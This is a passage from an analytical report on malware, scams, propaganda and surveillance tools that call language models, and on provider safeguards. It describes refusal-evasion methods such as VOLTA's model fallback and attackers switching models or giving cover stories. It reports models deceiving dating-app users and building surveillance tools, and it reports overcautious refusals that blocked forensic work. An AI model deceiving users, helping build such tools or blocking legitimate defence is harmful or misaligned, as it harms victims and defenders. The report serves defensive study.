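If the attacker supplies no key, NIK C2 looks for the victim's OpenAI key in the computer's settings, where developers often store one, and uses that. Talos considers this a deliberate feature. OpenAI then bills the victim. Mascellino reports that OpenAI's access logs show the victim's key and nothing that identifies the attacker. OpenAI still receives the text of the prompt, so a content check could flag the request, but closing the account would cut off the victim.

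Talos saw NIK C2 samples in the wild and identified at least three versions. It also found a live server with a security certificate whose name matched text inside the implant. It therefore concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working framework and not just a proof of concept. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for CLOSEDQUORUM, but it doesn't show how often attackers have used the OpenAI feature.

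Neither account reports that anyone has shut NIK C2 down. Blocking its calls to OpenAI would leave most of it working, because only one of its more than 52 commands calls the model. Other commands steal passwords, record keystrokes and take over remote sessions, and one locks the screen and demands a ransom without encrypting any files. The implant also has backup addresses for its control server.

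### Analysing stolen data: VOLTA and QUIETVAULT

VOLTA, which Talos reported two days after NIK C2, analyzes stolen data as a built-in step. In *Appraisal by AI*, Fetterman (2026) describes it as a mature program that steals passwords, payment cards, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. It then gathers information about the victim, such as their employer and home address, and uses the stolen sessions to find more, for instance by searching the victim's Gmail for receipts that confirm the address.

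VOLTA sends the collected information to a model, which ranks the victim's assets by how easily the attacker could turn them into money and assesses how careful the victim is about security. The prompt encourages the model to look for connections, such as a university's name in a password.

The requests go through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. VOLTA tries Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first. If the reply contains typical refusal phrases, VOLTA tries Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetterman infers that the developer expected refusals. The AI stage is optional, so the theft would succeed even if all three models refused.

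QUIETVAULT is one of the few programs in Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 list that Google had observed in real operations. It steals login tokens from software developers, then uses any AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for more secrets, so it needs no model access of its own.

### Did a model also write the malware?

For each of the eight cases, the public evidence does not show whether a model built the malware. LAMEHUG is the only one that researchers have described as AI-generated. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese et al., 2026) repeats a security company's statement that it was the first AI-generated malware a state had used in an active campaign. But Google's analysis shows only that a model generated commands while LAMEHUG was running, not who or what wrote the Python program that requested them.

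There is no known evidence that a model wrote MalTerminal, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY, CLOSEDQUORUM or PromptLock. Raz and colleagues describe the PromptLock program that directs the attack as their own work, and attribute only the Lua code generated at runtime to a model. Talos infers from the rapid addition of features to NIK C2 that a skilled team with malware experience is behind it. A team using a coding agent might work just as fast, but nothing found so far suggests that this team used one.

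PROMPTFLUX comes closest to being built by the same model it calls when it runs. If its self-rewriting had worked, the first copy would have called Gemini while running, and Gemini would have written the second copy in response. There is no evidence that a model wrote the original.

The lack of evidence shows little about how these tools were made, because the usual signs of a model's work often disappear. Google recognised a model's work in CANFAIL from the comments in its source code. It linked the phishing kit COINBAIT to the app builder Lovable through images on Lovable's servers and unusually wordy log messages. Compiling a program removes its comments, and CLOSEDQUORUM, NIK C2 and PromptLock are all compiled Go programs.

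Code quality doesn't reliably show whether a model built the malware either. Cisco Talos reports that some attackers who build with AI make limited tools they can hardly improve, while sophisticated attackers produce highly effective platforms. The conversation in which the malware was built would be much better evidence, but investigators who have only a copy of the malware don't have it.

### Does calling a model help the attacker?

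Ordinary malware can already steal passwords, encrypt files and take instructions. Malware that has to call a model also needs a network connection, a valid key, a model that doesn't refuse and a reply in the right format. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro consider stored keys and prompts a fundamental flaw in much of this malware, because defenders can search for them. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that the malware is also fragile, because it depends on keys that can be revoked.

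Calls to a language model also take time. In the recorded PromptLock run, encryption began only after about 75 seconds, whereas ordinary ransomware already contains its encryption code. LAMEHUG's requests never changed, so its developers could have stored a working set of commands instead of using a model.

Developers have found ways around some of these weaknesses. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest stable version of Gemini Flash, so retiring one model would not disable it. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key, CLOSEDQUORUM has several providers, VOLTA has fallback models, and NIK C2 can use the victim's key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes attackers using stolen keys, free services and unprotected servers. Malware that runs a local model needs no provider.

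These solutions bring back some of the work the model was supposed to save. PROMPTSPY, for example, can receive a new key only through an ordinary C2 channel, which its operators have to maintain and defenders can block. Using more providers also gives more companies a chance to notice the requests.

How much attackers gain depends on what they use the model for. Code that changes every time should be harder for antivirus software to recognise, and Raz and colleagues found that no two of PromptLock's generated scripts were identical. Hortea and colleagues tested this more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program many times, in four parts, and keeping only the versions that worked. A working version cost about $0.41, or $0.73 when the instructions told Claude to avoid its earlier designs. With those instructions, software that groups similar programs could not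 place at least 88% of the versions in any group for three of the four parts.

Yet a single fixed signature detected every version, because Claude never changed how the parts connected. The researchers warn that a program written in one piece might not have this weakness, and they did not test detection based on what a program does when it runs. PROMPTFLUX would have had a similar weakness, because every copy had to contain the same API key, which defenders could have looked for.

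Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models that could run on ordinary computers. Only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced a notable number of working scripts, succeeding in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. PromptLock's smaller model did much better, but it has 20 billion parameters and took up about 14 gigabytes. With the models in these two studies, an attacker who wants reliable code from a local model therefore needs a fairly powerful machine. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes.

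Raz and colleagues consider stealth another advantage, because PromptLock caused little of the disk and processor activity that often reveals ransomware. They attribute this to its choice of a few valuable files. An ordinary program that encrypted only nine files would also cause little activity. The model's contribution was to find those files, but a simple search for words such as "password" or "tax" might have found some of them too.

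Letting a model choose the next action saves the attacker labour. CLOSEDQUORUM could in principle run on many machines without an operator, and its traffic would go to services that thousands of legitimate programs also use. But Fetterman lists refusals, usage limits, badly formatted replies and predictable tie-breaking among its weaknesses. It has so few actions to choose from that a script that always stole data first and then set itself up to stay on the machine might do about as well, though no one has published a comparison. PROMPTSPY has a better reason to use a model, because screens differ from phone to phone and a fixed list of places to tap would often be wrong.

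Using a model makes the most sense for analysing stolen data. Ordinary code can find card numbers by their format, but it would struggle to work out a home address from a mixture of receipts and food orders, or to judge which of a thousand victims is worth an attacker's time. Talos argues that NIK C2 also removes the delay between stealing data and using it, a delay that used to give defenders time to notice a break-in. However, attackers can copy stolen data to their own computers and analyse it there with any model they like. Calling the model from the victim's machine saves them that step and, with NIK C2, may also save them from paying for the model, but defenders on the victim's network could notice the request to OpenAI.

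## What fraud, propaganda and surveillance tools have been found?

Fraud, propaganda and surveillance tools do harm only through what a model writes or reads, whereas malware does its damage on a victim's computer. These tools write to people who don't know that a program is behind the messages, or they read people's posts and sort those people for a government or a paying client. The evidence about how people built them is also better than the evidence for the malware. In several cases, one company's model helped build the tool and then ran inside it.

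### Dating apps and scam chatbots

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

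A user of one of these apps swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were Claude personas. Messages used up a quota, and the user paid for more with in-app coins, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Paid workers did what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video. A small model from another company gave these workers three suggested replies at a time to choose from. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

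OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a less automated scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia. Adverts for a fake dating agency targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent each man to Telegram. There, workers with ChatGPT and software calling OpenAI's API continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed the man to pay for a series of tasks, and the scammers finished with a larger demand that they called the "kill".

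The scammers had also asked ChatGPT how to integrate OpenAI's API and update the fake dating website. So a model gave some help in building the operation's software, though OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT wrote the receptionist chatbot. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify those figures.

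*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second Cambodian network, in which people did the prompting. Workers, some of whom may have been trafficked, used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The report describes no program that called a model by itself. The network may still have reached hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars each, so a scam of that size does not require automation. The dating apps reached far more people, but a user who buys coins to keep chatting probably loses much less than someone who sends their savings to a fake investment firm.

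Some toolmakers sell tools that their customers use to deceive people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that offered romance scammers a choice of AI models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ", or emotional intelligence. Other models improved the scammers' profile pictures. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. These were customers, so the number of victims could be much higher, or lower if many customers only tried the bot out.

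### Spam and propaganda

AkiraBot posts adverts for dubious search-ranking services in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. According to SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, the program copies text from a website, uses it to fill in a prompt template, and sends the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which writes an advert that mentions what the business does. Every advert is worded differently, so spam filters can't catch them just by looking for repeated text.

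The bot's logs listed more than 420,000 web domains that it had targeted since September 2024, and it had posted on at least 80,000 of them. Much of its code is for getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and disguising where its traffic comes from, neither of which involves a language model. SentinelLABS does not say whether a model helped write the code.

Anthropic traced a propaganda operation with about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation had Claude write articles, or rewrite real ones with a political slant, in a fixed format that software could publish directly. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

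A much smaller operation in Bangladesh used a program named "fake_news_3.py". Each batch it requested from Claude contained 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 descriptions of images for another model to draw. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube months ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which at that count averages three or four batches per account.

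Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes another operation, a commercial service with more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Claude chose what the accounts would write and decided whether they should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, depending on the client's aims. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their content went viral.

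Claude helped build a larger platform of this kind, which an Istanbul technology company sold for use in Malaysian elections. The company used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to make dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. It also had Claude rewrite real news reports for a fake outlet. The dashboards recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the company's figures.

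Large numbers of posts do not guarantee an audience. Anthropic found little response from real readers to most of the French agency's articles. OpenAI compared posts from a Russia-linked network whose operator had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One, on an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, on an account with 827 followers, had 57. The generated tweets apparently reached few people unless an established account posted them.

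### Surveillance

The monitoring tool in "Peer Review" was set up to run on Llama, and ChatGPT helped debug it. A sales pitch called it the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" and described it as collecting posts from platforms including X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the description of the tool and saw no sign that it ran on OpenAI's models.

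Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in Bamako, the capital, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier component.

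The finished platform, Lakana 360, runs on local models, so it stayed in operation after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The ban did cut off further engineering help. Unlike the conversation that produced the shop owner's review summariser, the one that produced Lakana 360 contained plenty of evidence of harm, because a program that intercepts a whole country's calls is rarely harmless.

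Other surveillance operations used a hosted model to analyze posts and news articles. Anthropic banned an account, apparently belonging to the commercial intelligence vendor S2T, that used Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic does not say whether software or a person sent the batches. A separate China-based operation ran an automated pipeline in which Claude scored 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for political sensitivity and turned them into government briefings on dissidents and other perceived threats.

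### Why a single message can look acceptable

A model might write, "I kept thinking about what you told me about your sister. How is she?" This is harmless in an app whose users know they are talking to an AI, but on one of the studio's dating apps it could persuade a lonely person to buy more coins.

Anthropic says the apps' system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each call, looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any exchange. Claude replied in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

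But a few of those exchanges did contain warning signs. Some users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning before replying in persona. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges it sampled. The result also describes Claude's behaviour, so we can't infer from it how often a separate moderation filter would have flagged the same conversations.

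Messages from other tools look acceptable for different reasons. A single polite advert from AkiraBot in a contact form is a minor nuisance, but the tool posted tens of thousands. The influence service could act by deciding to "like" a post, which gives a filter for abusive language almost nothing to check. The French agency's network sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Either version might pass as partisan journalism, and the manipulation is obvious only to someone who sees both. Political scientists also sort posts by the author's political leaning, so whether this is harmful depends largely on who receives the results.

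Some tools' calls made their purpose much more obvious. The Bangladeshi program requested fabricated news, and the China-based briefing operation told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. A check on a single call had a reasonable chance of catching either one.

### How the tools came to light

The table covers eleven of these tools. "None reported" means that the published account gives no evidence that a model helped build the tool.

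| Tool | Evidence of a builder model | Main runtime model | How the provider noticed | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Claude built them | Claude | Not stated | Banned the accounts, alerted other AI labs, Apple and Google |
| "Date Bait" | Scammers asked ChatGPT for help with the API | An OpenAI model | Not stated | Banned the accounts and one API customer |
| Telegram scam bot | None reported | Claude and others | Lead from an independent researcher | Not stated |
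| AkiraBot | None reported | GPT-4o mini | SentinelLABS shared its research | Disabled an API key |
| Influence service | None reported | Claude | Classifiers and analysis of many conversations | Banned the accounts |
| French agency's news sites | None reported | Claude | Investigations into influence operations | Banned the account, added detection |
| Bangladeshi news program | None reported | Claude | Internal investigation | Banned the accounts, added detection |
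| Malaysian election platform | Claude Code built its dashboards | Claude | Internal detection | Removed the account |
| "Peer Review" | ChatGPT debugged its code | Llama, as planned | The debugging requests | Banned the accounts |
| Lakana 360 | Claude did most of the engineering | Local models | Not stated | Banned the account, but the platform still runs |
| S2T's profiling platform | Claude helped build it | Claude | Not stated | Banned the account |

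Six of the eleven cases include some evidence of a builder model. In four of those six, the builder and the main runtime model came from the same company, and in the other two the runtime model was local. There is no confirmed case in which one company's hosted model built the tool and another's did most of the work at runtime. This pattern may reflect the available evidence more than the tools themselves, because a provider can most easily document both stages when both happen on its own systems.

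Nover, in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, reports that debugging requests from the developers of "Peer Review" alerted OpenAI to the surveillance tool. If the developers had fixed the code themselves, or with Llama, OpenAI might never have learned of it.

Outsiders also found tools that were already calling a provider's models as they ran. SentinelLABS discovered AkiraBot from archives of its code and logs dating back to September 2024, and OpenAI disabled an API key after receiving the research. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether it had noticed the bot before then. An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to the Telegram scam bot. Providers sometimes share such leads with one another.

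### How far can providers' reports be generalised?

Most of these cases come from companies' reports on misuse of their own products. A tool appears in such a report only if it used the company's model at some stage and the company noticed it, investigated it and decided to publish the case. We don't know how many tools each of these conditions excludes.

Anthropic has described the cases it publishes in different ways. In its first 2025 report, it called them representative of broader patterns on its platform, and in its August 2025 report it said they probably reflected behaviour across all frontier models. But in 2026 it said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. The later description is safer to rely on, because nobody outside the company can test the earlier claims without knowing how many cases it found and left out.

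Careless operators are probably overrepresented among the known cases. The Bangladeshi operator put "fake news" in his program's filename, and a few people in the "Date Bait" network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI learned about a large Chinese campaign against dissidents because a user linked to law enforcement had ChatGPT polish its status reports. Those reports described hundreds of staff and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. If the user had edited the reports on a local model too, OpenAI would not have seen them.

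For the same reason, we can't tell from these cases what proportion of harmful tools run on hosted models. Providers see tools that call their own models and seldom see the rest. Most of the runtime models in the table belong to Anthropic or OpenAI, which mainly reflects who published the reports. It isn't evidence that criminals prefer Claude or GPT, or that other companies' models are misused less.

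The figures for scale also vary widely in reliability. Anthropic could count the dating apps' messages because they passed through its systems, and SentinelLABS could count the websites in AkiraBot's logs. The figures for income from "Date Bait" and views on the Malaysian dashboards are claims by the operators, who may have wanted to impress a boss or a customer. OpenAI warns that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

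A similar problem affects OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. A scammer who asks for a friendly message in good Indonesian is harder to count than someone who pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is a scam, so the true ratio could be lower.

Outside evidence supports some of the findings. SentinelLABS worked from AkiraBot's own files, and Anthropic's description of the S2T platform closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which obtained a leaked company brochure. This evidence makes the individual cases more likely to be accurate, but it doesn't show how common such tools are. To estimate that, a provider would have to review a random sample of user accounts and publish the harmless results along with the harmful ones.

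In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's report contains no comparable count for fraud, propaganda or surveillance.

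## Do models refuse to build such tools?

Models sometimes refuse, mostly when the request is plainly for malware. But Claude built the studio's dating apps and did most of the engineering for Lakana 360, although Anthropic's current rules forbid both kinds of tool. A usage policy gives a provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a tool unless the model declines the request or a separate classifier blocks it.

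### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including API developers and the users of their products. It bans making malware, tools for denial-of-service attacks (which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working) and automated tools for breaking into many systems without permission. It also bans building, improving or maintaining software for deceptive campaigns or prohibited surveillance. Other clauses cover spam, scams and bots that claim to be human.

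Several clauses of Anthropic's usage policy apply to software that calls a model, though none singles it out. Users are responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through connected systems. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. The dating apps' instructions to Claude required the opposite. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists further banned uses, such as automated influence operations and harassment coordinated across several accounts.

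The bans on building apply even if the finished tool never calls Claude, as with Lakana 360. But many of the bans depend on purpose or permission, which the code may not reveal. The shop owner's review summariser wasn't designed for harassment, so she broke no rule by having a model write it. She would break Anthropic's ban on harassment only later, if she had Claude write the abusive messages. The policy also allows people to develop security tools for systems they own or have permission to test, so asking for the same program can break the rules when one person does it but not when another does.

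Anthropic (2025) added the section on attacks against computers and networks in September 2025, citing the risks of more capable agents. OpenAI bans accounts for building malicious tools, and Google has rules against building them as apps in AI Studio.

### How often models refuse

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards include tests in which its coding agent, Claude Code, receives both malicious and legitimate requests. Some requests are *dual-use*, meaning the result could help an attacker or a defender.

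Anthropic published three such cards between June and September 2026. The first came out with Claude Sonnet 5. The second, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser limits and is for vetted users. The third, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, describes tests without the extra safeguards that customers encounter. The cards' summaries compare each model with other Claude models and give no percentages for these tests.

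| Model | Malicious requests | Legitimate or dual-use requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Refused much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 | Wrongly refused more often than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Refused about as often as recent Claude models | Continued to help |
| Opus 5.5 | Refused least often of the models compared | Helped most often of the models compared |

Sonnet 5 became stricter with both malicious and legitimate requests, while Opus 5.5 was the most permissive with both. We would expect this if the models differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell attackers from defenders. Three comparisons without percentages can't establish that, but they show why a refusal rate for malicious requests means little without the rate for legitimate ones.

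The cards also describe weaknesses that matter for tool building. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse than Opus 5, though these tests did not involve coding tasks. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts and may leave such instructions out.

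Classifiers give some models a second layer of protection. Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade its safeguards, according to SC Media. An automated attacker with up to 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unlike real attacks, and said it had not yet seen anyone succeed with more complex, realistic ones.

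Those extra safeguards are for high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biology. A dating app with hidden AI personas doesn't attack computers, so a classifier trained to recognise hacking is unlikely to block it. Preventing people from building tools for fraud or propaganda therefore depends more on the model itself refusing to help.

None of these results gives a separate refusal rate for tools that call a model, so how often models refuse to build them is unknown. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is the closest in subject, because a model plans and runs a simulated covert operation, which resembles what the propaganda tools do. But the test measures how well a version of the model with reduced safety training can do this, not how often the released model refuses.

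The results also cover only Anthropic's models, so we can't infer from them how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would respond. The agents in Steinberg and Gal's experiment came from several developers and almost never refused, but this is mostly because each task looked routine and gave them little reason to refuse.

### What attackers' own logs contain

Coding agents leave a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos collected such records from malicious users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and published its findings in August 2026. The users had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The study could therefore cover several companies' products, unlike a provider's report.

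Talos divides the activity into three categories:

- **Writing malicious software**, including a denial-of-service tool and a program that collected passwords and keys from vulnerable servers.
- **Expanding criminal operations**, such as cryptocurrency scams.
- **Looking for security flaws**, sometimes for a legitimate reward and sometimes without any sign of permission.

Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Most of the users got what they wanted without sophisticated techniques, and refusals often came too late or led the user to go elsewhere. In one case, a model refused to probe an app for weaknesses, and the user switched to a model without such limits.

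In the denial-of-service case, the model objected only after the user had a working tool. The user, who seemed to know little about programming, said the tool was for testing a home network, and the model supplied the basic software. Later messages mentioned Android TVs, and the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly. The objections still had some effect, because a user who can't repair the code has to persuade the model again whenever something breaks.

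A scam chatbot comes closest to the tools in this report. A Russian-speaking user had a model build a bot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency, gave it keys and told it never to reveal that it was an AI. The bot presumably called a language model, though Talos does not say which. Talos notes that the chatbot was not overtly malware, although the same project included automated scanning and a credential store. A check of the chatbot's code alone might have found nothing wrong, but its instructions would have revealed much more.

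In another case, a model built and maintained a platform for sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. At first it called the plan "phishing-adjacent", because many of the recipients had never signed up. It later dropped the objection, although the user had given no proof that the recipients had signed up.

Models refused in some of the logs. One would not examine a company's systems without a written description of the permitted testing. Another agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data but would not change anything on a live system. A model working for a Brazilian user refused to make a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords or to run an exploit against a live website. In other sessions, a model helped the same user attack passwords.

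These logs are good evidence that safeguards can fail in real use, but they don't show how often. Talos gives no total number of logs or users, so "most" could mean most of ten or of several hundred. The individual cases range from two very long sessions to 64 sessions, and the one involving the password-collecting program has no conversation, only instruction files and output. Careless people are overrepresented, since everyone in the sample had left files exposed. People who gave up after a refusal are probably underrepresented, because they would have had no working tool or stolen data on their servers to attract attention.

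Talos's conclusion is compatible with Fable 5's perfect score. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on tasks already known to be offensive, whereas people in the logs often gave an innocent explanation. Talos also does not identify the model versions, so some conversations may predate the newer classifiers. At least one project, the bulk-mail platform, involved no hacking of the kind those classifiers are meant to detect.

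### The cost of refusing more

Providers that set their models to refuse every suspicious-looking request would also block legitimate work. Security testers write exploits to find out whether their clients are vulnerable, and ordinary developers need code that sends bulk email or reads stored passwords. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who do this work for a living.

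Even complete logs don't always show whether a user is a legitimate security tester. The Brazilian user worked on a test version of one application and had a report from a security company, which suggests a real consultancy. But the same user also tested passwords on servers that did not belong to the application's owner. Talos had 64 sessions to read and still found evidence for both interpretations, and a model that has only the current conversation has less evidence to judge from.

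Some of the other work in the logs appeared legitimate. One researcher had a model search for security flaws under a private bug bounty program, with written limits on which systems it could test. The model cooperated and helped document more than 40 findings. If a stricter model had refused, the company running the program might not have learned about them.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a program that emails a list of addresses, and 20 of them are scammers. If the model cannot tell which ones are scammers and refuses half of the requests at random, it turns away about 4,990 honest people and 10 scammers, who can then try another model.

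Anthropic describes this choice as a "safety margin" around the requests that its classifiers are meant to block. With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Anthropic used a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. By the release of Fable 5.1, it had reduced mistaken blocks, but that model's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.

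Benchmarks give some idea of how much safeguards hinder harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026), a software developer and blogger, compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The problem was greater with Fable 5 on ProgramBench, another coding test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks.

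Yet Endor Labs, a software security company, gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and had no refusals. Its benchmark tests whether a model can write safe code, so the requests were for defensive work. Apparently, the subject of security alone didn't trigger the classifiers. The three results together suggest that the rate of mistaken refusals varies greatly with the type of work, so a single overall rate would be misleading.

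Mistaken refusals do the most harm in emergencies. In July 2026, during a security breach at Hugging Face, the company's main cloud-hosted model refused to analyse forensic data, the traces that an attacker leaves behind. Cisco Talos says this delayed the company's response and calls such delays a "safety penalty". Defenders have to show a model malicious commands and code to ask what they do, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a local model without such restrictions as a backup.

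That incident does not prove Talos's broader claim that refusals give attackers the advantage. Talos doesn't say how long the delay lasted, how many similar cases there were, or how many attacks the same safeguards prevented. But the benefits of stricter refusals can also be small. The Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned for phishing and malware development coded faster and wrote more fluent messages with ChatGPT, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had given them anything beyond well-known techniques.

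Providers can avoid some of these mistakes by checking who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity work to apply for Mythos, while everyone else uses the more restricted Fable. Verification gives the provider information that no conversation contains. It suits an established security company better than a hobbyist or a firm dealing with its first breach. It wouldn't help with the shop owner, because her purpose was honest when she asked for the code.

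### Safeguards written into the tool

A builder model can also help while making misuse harder, most simply by asking what the tool is for. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raised concerns about a request's purpose earlier in conversations than previous models did, for example by asking about it before starting work. The user can lie, but a question at that stage comes before they have the code, and the provider can compare the answer with their later requests.

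The model can then write limits into the program. The table gives four that it might add to the review summariser.

| Safeguard | What it would do | How the shop owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Add a line to each email saying that an AI wrote it | Delete the line |
| Rate limit | Allow one email per recipient each night | Raise the number |
| Log | Record every message and recipient | Switch it off or delete the file |
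| Moderation step | Have a model check each draft for abuse before sending it | Skip the check |

In the harassment tool, the rate limit alone would have cut the abuse from 200 messages per customer each night to one. A moderation step would probably have caught openly abusive drafts, but it would have required up to 200 more model calls a night. Both safeguards would still work if the owner changed only the template and the recipient list.

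It is unknown how often models add such safeguards without being asked. Sonnet 5's questions about purpose are evidence of only one of these habits. The denial-of-service tool in Talos's logs had an authentication step, which the user told the model to remove. Talos does not say whether the model had added the step unasked. The model began to object at about that point, but Talos thinks this was probably because of the number of devices connecting to the tool, not the request to remove the step.

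The deployer can undo any of these safeguards because the program runs on their computer and its source code is ordinary text. Someone who can't program can ask another model to make the change, and the request may mention only removing a faulty email limit. A chatbot's disclosure that it is an AI is especially easy to remove, since the deployer writes the template. The dating studio and the cryptocurrency scammer both instructed their bots to hide that they were AI.

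Removable safeguards are still useful against carelessness. A rate limit can stop a programming mistake from sending thousands of emails, and a log helps an honest owner find out what went wrong. A limit is more likely to hold against a deployer who intends harm if someone else enforces it, such as the company that hosts the app or the provider of the model the app calls.

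## What can a provider see once the tool is running?

The company that serves the runtime model receives every call the tool makes, so it has far more chances to notice harm than the builder model's provider did. How much it can learn depends on what the calls contain, how long it keeps them, and whether its contract with the customer allows anyone to read them.

### One call, from arrival to log

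Suppose the shop owner's harassment tool calls a hosted model at two in the morning. The call goes through roughly six stages:

1. The API key identifies the account, and with it the owner's contact and payment details. The provider also receives the network address of the shop's server.
2. The provider records any identifier that the developer has attached for the person using the software.
3. Filters check the prompt, which here is the filled-in template.
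4. The model writes a reply, and filters check that too.
5. The provider usually stores the prompt, the reply and the filters' results for some weeks.
6. Software looks for patterns across the account's calls, and an employee may read some of them.

The identifier in the second stage exists because many accounts belong to companies whose apps serve thousands of people. OpenAI recommends that these companies send a "safety identifier" with each request. This code stays the same for each end user, and the developer makes it by scrambling the user's name or email address, so OpenAI can trace misuse to one person without learning who it is. Anthropic has a similar optional field, which it may use to help detect abuse, according to the documentation of its Ruby library on RubyDoc.info.

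These identifiers help when an honest developer has a dishonest user. Because they are optional, a deployer who intends harm can leave them out or invent a new one for every call. The shop's tool has no end users in this sense, since the customers who receive the abuse never use the software.

The filters look for different things. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, but it currently blocks individual end users only for suspicious work in biology or chemistry, and a filter for that purpose is not designed to stop a romance scam.

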